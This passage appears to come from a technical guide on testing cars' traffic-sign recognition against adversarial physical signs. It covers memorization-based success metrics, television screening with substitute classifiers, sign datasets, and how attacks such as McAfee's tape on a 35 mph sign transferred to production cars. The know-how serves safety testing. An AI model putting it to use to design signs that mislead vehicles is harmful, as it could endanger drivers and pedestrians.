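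A tester who has a recording of each approach can avoid both assumptions by using the order of the results. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) measures the longest run of consecutive images in which an attack succeeds, averaged over trials. For a hiding attack on a car with spatial memorization, the tester needs the longest run in which the classifier reads the real sign correctly. If that run lasts at least *t*, the car would memorize the sign and the attack would fail on that drive. The tester can then count such drives. This still requires a guess at *t* and a recording that includes every image. The 2026 study sampled only two images a second, which is too few if a car can memorize a sign in less than half a second.

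Until someone measures *t*, it is safer to treat SysHA and SysAA as warnings that an average can mislead than as substitutes for a driving test. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* relies more heavily on memorization. Its false stop sign worked in 47.8% of images at night, which the study counts as potentially 100% at the system level. If that rate held throughout the approach, SysAA would be 73% for two stretches and 96% for five, and dependence between images would lower both figures. The study's drives in production cars took place on a sunny afternoon with other signs, so they don't show whether the 100% figure is right.

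A single detection may also come too late for the car to act on it. In the same study's simulations, a false stop sign never made the car stop when the detector recognized it only once the car was about 15 metres away. A dashboard that showed the sign at that distance would still have been wrong. A tester should therefore score the display and the car's response separately.

### How test speed changes the result

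The speed *v* appears in both formulas, so the same sign may give different results in a slow test and a fast one. Wang and colleagues started each run about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the limit on the car park roof. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed, but would take only 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h.

Suppose a hiding attack works in 90% of images at every distance, and *t* is one second. The car has about 22 chances to memorize the sign in the 5 mph test and between three and four in the 50 km/h test. SysHA is then 0.9^22.4, or about 9%, at 5 mph and 0.9^3.6, or about 68%, at 50 km/h. These figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has measured them in a car.

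The effect is the opposite for an appearing attack. If a false sign works in 10% of images, SysAA is about 91% at 5 mph and 32% at 50 km/h. A slow test can therefore make a car look more resistant to attacks that hide signs, and more vulnerable to false signs, than it would be on the road. It may also overstate how well the car reads signs when there is no attack, since the camera gets more chances to find each one.

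The real effect is probably smaller than the calculation suggests. At 5 mph, the car moves only 2.2 metres in a second, so the sign looks much the same from one second to the next. A camera that misses the sign once is likely to miss it again, so the 22 chances are worth fewer than 22 independent ones. Speed may also change the success rate itself, because images taken from a faster car are more blurred. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A tester could check the size by driving past the same sign at two speeds.

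The low speed may be one reason so few hiding attacks worked on the four cars. It also makes the two combinations that worked more worrying, because the car had about 22 seconds to find the stop sign and would have much less time on a normal road.

### When the car reads the wrong sign

SysHA covers real signs that the car misses, and SysAA covers signs that it detects but that aren't there. Neither covers misclassification, where the car detects a real sign but reads it as a different one. In that case, the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one.

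Suppose a car approaches an altered 30 sign, reads it as 80 between 50 and 30 metres away, and reads it correctly from then on. At constant speed, it misreads the sign in 40% of the images. It will display 80 if it keeps the first reading it memorized, but 30 if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the readings taken farthest from the sign decide the outcome in the first design, and those taken nearest decide it in the second. With a stop sign, a car that accepts later readings might switch between the right sign and the wrong one, or show both, and the tester would have to decide whether that counts as a failure.

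A car may also use a rule between these two. Mishra and colleagues' system keeps the last five readings of each sign and takes the most common one. If enough of the readings agree and their average confidence is high, the system locks the result and changes it only on strong contrary evidence. With such a rule, a brief or uncertain misreading at long range would do little harm, but a confident one could persist after the sign had become easy to read.

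Manufacturers have a good reason to give later readings more weight. In Groß and colleagues' series, the error rate fell as the sign grew in the image, so the last readings were the most reliable. It is not known whether production cars weight readings this way, and Wang and colleagues left the question to later research.

A tester could adapt the memorization experiment to check, with ordinary signs, whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The tester would show a parked car a 30 sign for three seconds, replace it with a 50 sign in the same spot for three more, hide that sign too, and drive past. If the car displays 50, the later reading has probably replaced the earlier one. If it displays 30, the car has probably kept the first. The tester should then repeat the test with the signs in the opposite order, in case the car displays the lower limit regardless of order.

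## Screening signs with a screen and a substitute classifier

It would take too long to drive a production car past every altered sign that might mislead it. Morgulis and colleagues had about 1,500 candidates, all speed-limit signs, and each would have needed a full-size print and a drive. They expected fewer than 5% to mislead the car, so they screened the candidates on a television and printed only the most promising ones. Researchers still work in this order. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, for example, describes tests on open models as well as on production cars.

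### The television rig

Morgulis and colleagues called their method "TV in the loop". A television displayed the candidates, and a camera at the same height photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away. The researchers varied the angle between screen and camera by up to 45 degrees horizontally and 15 degrees vertically. At each position they took two photographs per candidate, one of the altered sign and one of the original. They then ran the photographs through a substitute classifier, because the production system worked only in a moving car.

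Using a television saves both printing and time, because it can show the whole batch of signs before anyone has to move the camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. With physical signs, each new candidate needs another round of photographs.

A tester can also use software instead of a camera. Woitschek and Schneider (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, generated 1,000 views of each sign, with random rotation, perspective, colour, size and background noise. Their classifier read 94.2% of the unaltered signs correctly in these views, compared with more than 99.9% of the standard test images. This method is cheaper than a rig, but the researchers had designed their altered signs to withstand the same distortions. The test therefore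 could not reveal problems caused by distortions they had not thought of, some of which a real camera would add.

Some of those distortions come from the rig. A screen is a regular grid of coloured dots, and a camera sensor is also a grid. When the two grids are similarly fine in the image, they can produce false stripes called moiré patterns, as *Video Demoireing using Focused-Defocused Dual-Camera System* (2025) explains. Slightly defocusing the camera reduces the stripes but also blurs the sign.

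The size of the image matters even more. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed the same 20 pictures in four ways and gave the photographs to 12 versions of common image classifiers. The pictures came from a general collection, not a set of road signs. With small prints and automatic exposure, the classifiers were right 53.9% of the time on average. Zooming in raised this to 60.9%, larger prints to 86.3%, and both together to 87.6%.

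The settings also changed which exposure method looked better. In an existing set of photographs of the same pictures, a technique for choosing the exposure beat automatic exposure by about 20 percentage points, but automatic exposure was slightly ahead in all four of the new set-ups. A change of zoom could similarly alter which signs pass a screening test, so a tester should report the sign's size on the screen, the distance, the zoom and the exposure.

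The number of pixels a sign takes up in a photograph depends on its size as well as its distance from the camera. A sign shown on the screen at half its real size takes up as many pixels from 10 metres as a full-size sign would from 20 metres. Morgulis and colleagues give the distances but not the size of the signs on the screen.

### Why a different classifier reads the photographs

The classifier that screens the signs has to differ from the one researchers used to design them. A sign designed to mislead a particular network will usually mislead that network again, which is little evidence that it will mislead a car with unknown software. If the sign also misleads a network that was not used to design it, it is more likely to mislead the car.

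Morgulis and colleagues designed their signs with two versions of one network, then tested whether the signs also fooled DenseNet, a network with a different arrangement of layers. DenseNet classified 99.6% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly. However, all three classifiers used the same collection of German signs, so they may share weaknesses that a car's software does not have.

The test is too easy if the substitute classifier is closely related to the network the attack was designed on. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), attacks transferred between ResNet50 and ResNet101, two sizes of the same design, with a success rate of up to 95%. The lowest rate between any two networks was 69%, from Inception v3 to MobileNet v2. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports rates of up to 74.0% between some networks, but attacks designed on three common networks transferred poorly to a fourth with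 a different architecture. A sign that fails the screening may therefore still mislead the car, and one that passes may not mislead it.

### Calculating the success rate

Morgulis and colleagues scored each sign by its physical adversarial success rate. They left out any view in which the classifier misread the unaltered sign, because the alteration cannot have caused that error. The score is the share of the remaining views in which the classifier misread the altered sign:

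success rate = (views with the original read correctly and the altered sign misread) ÷ (views with the original read correctly)

One of their signs scored 0.96 over 28 views. If the classifier read the original correctly in all 28, it must have misread the altered sign in 27, since 27/28 is 0.964.

Now suppose the classifier misread the original sign in four views at steep angles, so only 24 views count. If the one correct reading of the altered sign comes from one of those 24, the score is 23/24, or 0.958. If it comes from one of the four discarded views, the score is 24/24, or 1.

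The difference grows as more views drop out. If the original fails in 20 views, only eight remain, and one correct reading of the altered sign lowers the score to 7/8, or 0.875. A sign can have two correct readings and still score above 0.9 if it has 28 valid views, but it can have none if it has ten or fewer. A tester should therefore report the number of valid views beside the score.

Without this check, a harmless alteration could look effective. If the classifier misreads both versions of a sign in the four steep views and reads both correctly in the other 24, dividing by all 28 views would give the alteration a success rate of 14% instead of the correct rate of zero.

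The formula counts any misreading as a success. An altered 50 sign meant to look like a 100 sign still succeeds if the classifier reads it as 80. On the track, the researchers looked for the intended limit, so a sign could score well on the screen because of errors that would not count in a track test. The classifier also had to choose one of eight speed limits, whereas a car can show no sign at all.

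### From 1,500 candidates to a few dozen

About 100 of the 1,500 candidates scored above 0.9. The researchers narrowed these by hand to a few dozen, then chose which to print. They favoured high scores but also wanted a range of faint and obvious alterations. They judged visibility by eye because the usual numerical measures of how much an image has changed did not match what a person would notice.

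Picking the highest scores out of 1,500 overstates how well those signs work, because some pass by luck. If the results in separate views are independent, a sign that misleads the classifier in 85% of all possible views has about a 19% chance of meeting the threshold of at least 26 out of 28. A tester can correct for this by photographing the selected signs again from new positions and reporting only the new scores.

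It is also unclear how much the screening helped. About 40% of the printed signs later misled the car, but the researchers printed only high-scoring signs. Testing a few low-scoring signs on the same track would have shown whether the score predicts which signs mislead the car.

### Choosing a substitute

High accuracy on ordinary signs is a poor basis for choosing a substitute classifier. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight networks on US signs, all of which read more than 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then tested three of the networks by moving a camera towards printed stop signs pinned to a wall. Altered signs misled one network in 100% of images and another in none.

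The results also depended on which country's signs the networks were trained on. One network had a 100% failure rate when trained on US signs. When the researchers trained it on German signs instead, the rate fell to 1.7% for a faint alteration and 39.1% for an obvious one. The network that had resisted every attack when trained on US signs failed on every image with the obvious alteration when trained on German signs. The number of sign types may explain part of the difference, since the US data had 16 and the German data had 43. Still, a tester with a car sold in the United States should not rely on a classifier trained only on German signs.

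The largest current collection is TS-1M, which Zhao, Qi and colleagues describe in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026). They assembled it from existing datasets and other public sources, and it has 1,267,558 images of 454 sign types. They enlarged the collection by about 30% by rotating, recolouring or blurring existing images, so probably a little under a million of the images are originals. TS-1M includes older datasets such as GTSRB, the German collection that Morgulis and colleagues used, so classifiers trained on TS-1M and GTSRB share some training images.

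Zhao and colleagues also tested classifiers on signs from a region left out of the training data. ResNet50, a common network, classified 94.9% of German signs correctly but only 84.6% of Polish ones. CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, classified 97.2% of the Polish signs correctly. A broad collection of training images can make up for missing local ones, but how well depends on the model and the country.

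The table lists the main choices. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes the Mapillary collection, and *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) gives the sizes of GTSDB and CCTSDB2021.

| Dataset | Where the signs are | Sign types | Size | What a tester can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,839 images of single signs | Classifier |
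| GTSDB | Germany | 3 broad groups | 900 road scenes | Detector |
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,855 signs | Classifier |
| ARTS | United States | 175 | 36,187 signs | Detector or classifier |
| CCTSDB2021 | China | 3 broad groups | 18,356 road scenes | Detector |
| INTSD | India, at night and in bad weather | 41 | 14,044 signs | Detector or classifier |
| Mapillary | Worldwide | More than 300 | 100,000 street scenes, 52,000 of them fully labelled | Detector or classifier |
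| TS-1M | Worldwide | 454 | 1,267,558 images of single signs | Classifier |

Even a worldwide collection can have gaps. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports that about 2.5% of the Mapillary collection is Canadian and that all the LISA images come from San Diego. It introduces CALISA, a set of 40 sign types with 1,200 images each, of which about 39% are Canadian. Worn signs are also rare in most collections, and *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) offers computer-generated images of them, made with help from the city of Karlsruhe.

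The substitute should cover the sign types that the car supports, and preferably others that look like them. Most classifiers choose from a fixed list, so one that covers only speed limits will classify a stop sign as a speed limit. When Mishra and colleagues tested their open system on unfamiliar designs and sign types, its accuracy was 37%, compared with 75% in dense traffic. Its most common mistake was to classify an unknown sign, with high confidence, as a type it covered.

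A tester needs a detector for some attacks, such as those that hide a sign. A classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign, so it cannot show whether a car would have found the sign. Testing hiding attacks also requires road scenes with the position of each sign marked. Wang and colleagues downloaded stop-sign detectors already trained on COCO, a general image collection, and trained their own detectors for US speed limit signs on ARTS.

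Input resolution alone can determine whether a sign misleads a classifier. Morgulis and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one with inputs of 32 × 32 pixels and the other with inputs of 128 × 128. Signs designed on the 128 × 128 network were effective against the 32 × 32 network, but almost none of the signs designed on the 32 × 32 network misled the 128 × 128 one. A tester who screens with only one of them could therefore keep or reject nearly the whole batch because of its input resolution.

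Higher resolution is not always more realistic, though. A sign that is 10 pixels wide at 200 metres reaches 32 pixels at about 63 metres and 128 pixels at about 16 metres. When the sign is more than about 16 metres away, the software has to enlarge the image to fit the larger network, which adds no detail. Small images are also harder to read. ResNet50's accuracy on TS-1M fell from 92.6% overall to 87.7% on signs smaller than 30 × 30 pixels.

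The most accurate model may not resemble the one in a car. Mishra and colleagues cite a Mobileye camera chip that performs five trillion operations a second. LLaVA, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, needs about 6.2 trillion operations to read one sign, so the chip would take more than a second. A small network is a more plausible substitute, but small networks also differ widely. Pavlitska and colleagues found that LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the networks that most studies attack, are much easier to mislead than general-purpose ones.

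It is therefore best to use substitutes from at least two model families. In the car tests by Wang and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks worked only when developed on Faster R-CNN, and the other only when developed on YOLO v5. With either model alone, they would have missed one of the failures. When the substitutes disagree about a sign, the tester should report each score, since an average would hide the disagreement.

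### What the rig leaves out

The camera and the television stand still, so the photographs have no motion blur. In a car at 50 km/h, the camera moves 14 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and vibration adds to the blur. The blur could spoil an alteration that depends on fine detail, but it could also make a genuine sign harder to read, so it is hard to tell in which direction its absence biases the rig's results.

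A television also produces its own light, whereas a road sign's brightness depends on the sun, the weather and headlights. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux in their rooftop tests, far brighter than a normal room. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) lists shadows and natural light among the ways to attack sign classifiers. Its training method made classifiers up to 12.5 percentage points more robust to shadows. A rig in a room with constant lighting would not reveal a weakness to shadows.

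At night, a road sign's reflective surface sends headlight beams back towards the car. A printed alteration may reflect less than the rest of the sign, and so look quite different from its picture on the television. Darkness also makes signs harder to find. Mishra and colleagues' system had a detection score of 56.6% on unlit roads, compared with 73.1% in dense city traffic at night. Its precision in naming signs fell less, from 75.2% to 68.1%. A rig that gives the classifier cropped photographs would miss most of this problem.

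The rig has no tracking either, so a success rate of 0.96 applies to individual frames. If the signs on the television were full size, the rig covered only the stretch from 15 to 7 metres, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in about 0.6 seconds. A car with spatial memorization could have stored the correct limit well before reaching that stretch. The rig also leaves out the car's display rules, so it cannot show what the driver would see.

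### Driving with an open system

A tester can restore some of what the rig leaves out by driving with an open system. Mishra and colleagues put a webcam on a tripod in the middle of the dashboard and connected it to a $399 small computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. Their software detected, tracked and classified signs during a 55-minute, 26 km drive. The car averaged 31 km/h and reached 71 km/h.

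The system processed 31.63 images a second in the laboratory, using recorded video of dense traffic, but only 16.18 in the car. Detection and tracking took 65.7 milliseconds in the car instead of 36.8, and classifying each sign took 35.0 instead of 21.9. The researchers suspected that the extra work of capturing images and keeping logs, and changes in the processor's speed, caused the delay, but they did not measure each effect. Overheating is an unlikely cause, because the computer was about 6°C cooler in the car.

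The comparison is not quite fair, because the webcam supplied only 30 images a second and the laboratory test had no such limit. The difference still matters to anyone who tests a substitute on recordings, because software that analyses every recorded image may get about twice as many chances to read a sign as it would in the car. The tester should first measure how many images a second the software analyses on the road, then remove images from the recording to match that rate.

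To save time, the system ran its detector on only every third image, or about five times a second. At 71 km/h, the car travelled about 4 metres between detections. The software needed at least three matching readings to identify a sign, so the car travelled at least 8 metres from the first reading to the last. The researchers warn that the system may not get enough readings of signs that are visible only briefly, such as those at motorway exits.

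An open system works with real blur, light and reflections, and the tester can inspect every image, rectangle and confidence score to find out why a sign is missing from the display. But it uses the tester's own tracking and display rules, which may differ from those in a production car.

The open system is most useful when it runs in the same car as the production system. If both misread a faded sign, the cause is probably the sign or the light. If only the production system misreads it, the cause is more likely to be its software, its map or its camera's view.

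## How far results from substitute classifiers hold for production cars

An adversarial sign's success against open models does not reliably predict its effect on a production car. In the few studies that took such signs from the laboratory to production cars, a sign could mislead open models in nine images out of ten and have no effect on a car, or do poorly on open models and still mislead a car on every pass. The success rates in those studies range from 6.67% to 97%, but they measure different things, so none of them is a general rate of transfer.

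### What happened when researchers used real cars

For *Rogue Signs* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues printed adversarial signs and filmed them in drive-by tests. The signs had a success rate above 95%, but against a research classifier. Morgulis and colleagues extended the same group's methods and tested the resulting signs on a production system. They placed altered and unaltered speed-limit signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove one car past them for several laps. They varied the car's speed from 30 to 70 km/h and its position in the lane, and tested for several hours as the light changed. About 40% of the altered signs either made the car report the intended false limit or froze its TSR for about a minute. A sign that worked once worked on almost every lap.

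Researchers at the security company McAfee found an error that affected a car's speed as well as its display. According to McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they began with a classifier connected to a webcam. It read signs correctly when stickers were placed at random, and misread a 35 mph sign as 45 mph only when the stickers were in particular positions. The researchers then showed signs with stickers to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had Mobileye cameras with the EyeQ3 chip. The display showed 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers, but a single small piece of tape still caused the error. In one demonstration, the cruise control began accelerating the car towards 85 mph and the driver braked.

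McAfee describes the error as highly reproducible and gives the number of tests in a separate document. The researchers also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera. The car did not appear to make the same error, though they call that testing "very limited".

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested a new car of an unnamed model with a 40 km/h sign. They altered one copy of the sign so that the car would not detect it, and another so that the car would mistake it for some other sign. The car had displayed the unaltered sign, but it did not display 40 after passing either altered copy. Wang and colleagues, who checked with Jia's team, report that the team tried each attack only once.

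Their hiding method, FTE, never worked when Wang and colleagues later tested it on four cars, along with RP2 and SIB. The only two successes among the 30 combinations they tested were RP2 developed on Faster R-CNN and SIB developed on YOLO v5, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, reports the highest success rate, 97% overall. They drove two production cars past false signs, some directly ahead and some at the side, while a person in the back seat watched the displays. They made ten passes per scenario. They do not give the number of scenarios, but 29 successes in 30 passes would round to 97%.

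| Study | Cars | Signs and intended error | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One, unnamed | Speed limits in km/h, misread as another limit | Several laps | About 40% of preselected signs worked, on almost every lap |
| McAfee | Two Teslas from 2016 | 35 mph limit, misread | Repeated tests | Read as 85 mph, with high reproducibility |
| McAfee | One 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera | 35 mph limit, misread | Very few | No misreading |
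| Jia and colleagues | One, new and unnamed | 40 km/h limit, hidden or misread | One per attack | Both attacks worked |
| Wang and colleagues | Four, from 2023 and 2024 | Stop sign and 25 mph limit, hidden | Three for each of 30 combinations | Two combinations worked every time and 28 never did |
| Ma and colleagues | Two, unnamed | False 5 km/h limit and false children-crossing sign | Ten per scenario | 97% of passes |

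These appear to be the latest results for production systems. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a newer test in which researchers mounted a camera in a car and drove towards a 30 km/h sign at up to 10 km/h. The drive added realistic motion, but this was still a substitute test because open models, not the car's own TSR, read the recorded images. The attack also used infrared light, and the camera had no infrared filter, so the result would carry over only to cars whose cameras let enough of that light through.

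### Why 40%, 6.67% and 97% are not comparable

The 40% rate applies only to signs that had already done well when shown on a television. Suppose Morgulis and colleagues printed 30 of their 1,500 candidates and 12 misled the car. The rate for the whole batch would be 0.8% if none of the other 1,470 would have worked, and 40% if the screening had made no difference. The true rate is probably in between, but nobody drove past the rejected signs to measure it.

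Wang and colleagues chose three published methods that had already transferred between open models and developed each on two substitutes. They then tested the resulting signs on every car that supported the sign type, without first screening individual signs in this way. Their 6.67% is therefore closer to what a tester should expect from a promising method before picking its best signs. They might have found more signs that worked if they had made hundreds per method and screened them.

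The three percentages are also calculated over different units. The 40% is a share of signs, the 6.67% is an average over combinations of car, sign and attack, and the 97% is a share of passes. If a tester drives past one sign ten times and the attack works each time, the success rate over those passes is 100%, regardless of how other designs performed.

The studies also differ in scoring, since Wang and colleagues counted a blank display as a success for hidden signs and Morgulis and colleagues did not. Counting blank displays as successes would have left Morgulis and colleagues' 40% unchanged or raised it.

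The 6.67% is far below the 51.6% average of the transfer rates in the original papers (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE), but the two figures differ in measure, signs and systems. The original rates are frame-level results from open models. The 89.8% matches the average for Jia and colleagues' hidden 40 km/h sign on four detectors that they had not used to design it.

The gap is unlikely to come from poor copies of the attacks. The code for the three methods was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them and compared the rebuilt versions with the originals, using the same models and distances. The rebuilt RP2 scored 60.5% against the original's 63.5%, SIB 84.5% against 60.5%, and FTE 98.7% against 98.8%. None of the rebuilt attacks was clearly weaker on its own model, though they could still transfer less well than the originals.

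### Hidden signs, false signs and the car's memory

Attacks that hide a sign transferred better between open models than attacks that invent one. Jia and colleagues' hiding attack misled the four other detectors in 71% to 98% of images, while their false-sign attack did so in 12% to 55%. They argue, plausibly, that a hiding attack only has to remove the features a detector uses, whereas a false sign has to imitate the features of a particular sign.

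In the car tests, the order was reversed, with success rates of 6.67% for hiding signs and 97% for making false ones appear. Spatial memorization could explain the reversal, since it makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Wang and colleagues' system-level estimates were also lower for hiding than for appearing. For SIB on six open models not used in its design, they estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

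But the 97% could have occurred without memorization. Ma and colleagues used YOLO v5 to design their false 5 km/h sign, which misled that model in 98% of images and Faster R-CNN in 84%. If a car's software behaved like either model, it would probably have displayed the sign even without memorization.

The new method was also much stronger than the older ones on open models. A computer simulation tested each method's false stop sign on the seven detectors not used to design it. SIB's sign misled them in about 5% of images on average, and the new method's sign did so in about 83%. The gap between 6.67% and 97% may therefore come from a better attack, an easier goal or both.

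Differences in procedure probably matter less, because two researchers worked on both studies and the later study followed the earlier one's protocol for clearing the car's memory.

A tester could separate the effects of method and goal by using SIB to make both a hidden and a false stop sign, then driving the same car past both. If memorization matters as much as the model implies, the false sign should succeed far more often than its frame-level score suggests. Nobody has published such a comparison on a production car.

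Wang and colleagues report a result that counts against memorization as the whole explanation. One of their cars showed no evidence of storing the signs it had detected, so it should have been the easiest to fool with a sign altered to escape detection. Yet it displayed the stop sign in all 18 runs with altered signs. Both successful attacks were on a car that kept signs in memory for at least a minute.

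This does not rule out memorization as one cause, because the scoring may have given the car without a memory a similar advantage. An attack failed if the car displayed the stop sign at any point before passing it, and the approach at 5 mph took about 22 seconds. The two cars also had different software, and the one without a memory may have had a better detector.

Memorization is even less informative about the results from McAfee and from Morgulis and colleagues. The cars they tested detected a sign but misread its number, so the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one.

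### Does the model predict the car results?

Wang and colleagues also compared the car results with their memorization model. They printed stop signs altered to hide them from detectors, filmed them outdoors and ran six open models on the images: YOLO v8, YOLOS, DETR, two versions of Faster R-CNN, and Mask R-CNN. The attacks worked in 39.1% of images on average. SysHA, the estimate that accounts for memorization, averaged 12.6% (14.5% for RP2, 12.4% for SIB and 11.0% for FTE).

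They consider the 12.6% similar to the 6.67% on the cars and take this as a sign that memorization may be a major factor. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the 12.6% covers only stop signs, while 18 of the 30 combinations on the cars involved speed limits, and all 18 failed. For stop signs alone, two of 12 combinations worked, or 16.7%. The model does not apply to the car without a memory, and leaving that car out raises the rate to two of six, or 33%, which is higher than the model suggests. Six combinations on one car are too few to reject the model, but they don't support it either.

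The speeds also differ. The 12.6% is an average for 25 to 35 mph, but the cars drove at 5 mph, so they had much longer to memorize each sign. The model's prediction for the car tests would therefore be below 12.6%, which makes the match with the stop-sign results worse.

The average also hides large differences between models. If all six models had the same average success rate at each distance, the formula would give only about 3% over the same speeds and memorization times. To reach 12.6%, some pairings of attack and model must have scored far above the average, and many others were probably close to zero. The car results were similarly uneven, with two combinations that always worked and 28 that never did. This unevenness is more useful to a tester than the similarity of the two averages, because an average transfer rate is a poor guide to how any particular car will respond.

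### Different cars, signs and countries

McAfee's test is the only one that compared an older and a newer camera from the same supplier. The newer camera was not misled, and Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent versions dealt with the problem. But the researchers had made their sign by removing stickers for as long as the older camera still misread it, so the sign was fitted to that camera's weakness. A new search might have found a different weakness in the newer camera. The result is better evidence that Mobileye had fixed one error than that newer cameras are harder to mislead.

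This result is also weak evidence about later Teslas. Fortune (2020) reports that Tesla stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016, so later models are not just updated versions of the car that failed.

It is also unclear what kind of error McAfee found. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye responded that a person could have misread the sign too, while McAfee found that many people did not notice the alteration. Both can be true, since someone may overlook a piece of tape and still misread the number. If Mobileye is right, the test partly measured how well the system reads a damaged sign. That would help explain why the error carried over so easily, because a changed digit can confuse any reader. McAfee could have checked this by asking drivers to read the sign from a normal distance.

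Across the studies, newer cars did not consistently resist attacks better than older ones. Attacks succeeded against the 2016 Teslas and against the new car that Jia and colleagues tested. The 2023 and 2024 cars resisted nearly every attack, but the cars in the later study by Ma and colleagues displayed false signs almost every time. The studies also differed in their attack methods and goals, so these results cannot show whether TSR is becoming more robust.

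The effect of sign type is easier to isolate, because one of Wang and colleagues' cars read both stop signs and speed limits. Two of the six attacks hid the stop sign from that car, but none hid the 25 mph sign. Differences between cars therefore cannot explain this result, but the substitutes could, because they had learned stop signs and speed limits from different image collections. The car also had to display a stop sign before passing it, but a speed limit only on passing it.

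Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune accuracy separately for each type of sign. They also suggest that a production system may be more vulnerable than open models because its maker wanted fewer false alarms. They could not test either idea without access to the software. The second is plausible for stop signs. If a car requires strong evidence before it reports a stop sign, it will rarely report one that isn't there, but an attacker can more easily hide a real one.

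It is impossible to separate the effect of the country from other differences between the studies, because no study tested the same production system with signs from two countries. Morgulis et al. developed their signs on German images, Wang et al. used US speed limits, and Jia et al. and Ma et al. used a Chinese collection. Open networks can change from robust to vulnerable when researchers retrain them on another country's signs, so a result for a US model may not hold for its European version.

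### What a substitute result justifies

If a substitute classifier misreads a sign, that is a reason to test the sign on a car, but it doesn't show that the car will misread it too. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate of the three hiding methods, 89.8%, yet it failed in all ten combinations on Wang and colleagues' four cars. Publishing only the transfer rate would have given a misleading picture of those cars.

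A substitute gives stronger evidence when it closely resembles the target. Woitschek and Schneider, who work for the car-parts supplier ZF, tested this in a feasibility study without a car. They treated an open classifier as a closed target and trained copies of it using only the labels it gave to images. They then used the copies to design altered stop signs, which the target classified as 60 limits in 77% to 96% of simulated views. With less visible alterations, the rates were 71% and 56% for the two copies they tried. In both tests, the copy with the same architecture as the target produced the highest rate.

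An outside tester could hardly make such a copy of a car's TSR. For most of their copies, Woitschek and Schneider started with 430 images, ten for each of 43 sign types, and doubled the set in every round of training. If each label took a five-minute drive, the first 430 would take about 36 hours. The substitutes in the car studies were not copies of the production systems, so the rates from Woitschek and Schneider's study are much too optimistic for those substitutes.

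The opposite inference, that a car is safe because a substitute did well, is more dangerous. RP2's reported transfer rate was 18.9%, yet one RP2 sign kept a stop sign off a car's display in all three runs. SIB's rate was below 50%, and one of its signs did the same. A tester who tried only the method with the highest transfer rate on the cars would have chosen FTE and missed both failures.

McAfee's researchers needed four stickers in particular positions to mislead their webcam classifier, but one piece of tape was enough to mislead the Teslas. If the researchers had relied on the classifier alone, they would probably have dismissed the sign with the tape as harmless.

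A useful screening test can still reject many effective signs if it rejects a large share of the batch. Morgulis and colleagues had about 100 signs above their threshold and 1,400 below it. If 40% of the first group and 3% of the second would mislead the car, there would be 40 effective signs above the threshold and 42 below it. Screening would then have raised the success rate from about 5.5% for the whole batch to 40%, but missed just over half of the effective signs.

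Screening signs with a substitute classifier can miss some that the car would misread. This hardly matters to an attacker, or to a researcher who only wants to show that a weakness exists, because one effective sign is enough. A tester who wants to know how often a car fails should also drive it past a random sample of the signs that the substitute read correctly. If the car misreads some of them, the tester can estimate how many the screening misses. If it reads them all correctly, that is evidence that the screening misses few, but only for this car and these signs. A larger sample makes that evidence stronger.

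All of these comparisons used adversarial signs, so they don't show how well a substitute predicts errors on signs that are faded, dirty or partly hidden. It might predict those errors better, because a loss of contrast makes a sign harder for any camera to read, whereas many adversarial patterns exploit weaknesses specific to one network. A tester can check this the same way, by driving the car past some worn signs that the substitute reads well and some that it reads badly.

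## Running the real camera or the whole car in a laboratory

Errors found on substitute classifiers carry over unreliably to production systems, so a tester eventually needs the production hardware. A bench test uses that hardware and its closed software but simulates the drive. The tester shows the camera pictures of a road and supplies the other signals that the camera or the car would receive on a real drive. This removes the doubt about whether errors transfer, but the simulation may now cause errors of its own.

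### A camera on a bench

A test stand at a technical university in Częstochowa, Poland, uses an S-CAM 3.5, a front camera with the same Mobileye EyeQ3 chip as the Teslas that McAfee misled. The camera sits on an aluminium frame and views a monitor through an extra lens that imitates the effect of a windscreen. A small module imitates a Fiat's on-board computer and gives access to the camera's calibration, memory and error reports.

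The camera sends its results over a CAN bus at 500,000 bits a second. Each message is a string of numbers, and a database file gives the meaning of each group of bits. The data for a sign include its type, any supplementary sign below it, its position and a region code. A script looks up the type and displays the matching Polish sign, which the tester can compare with the one on the monitor. A tester without the database file could show the camera one sign at a time and note which numbers change. This is much quicker on a bench than in a moving car.

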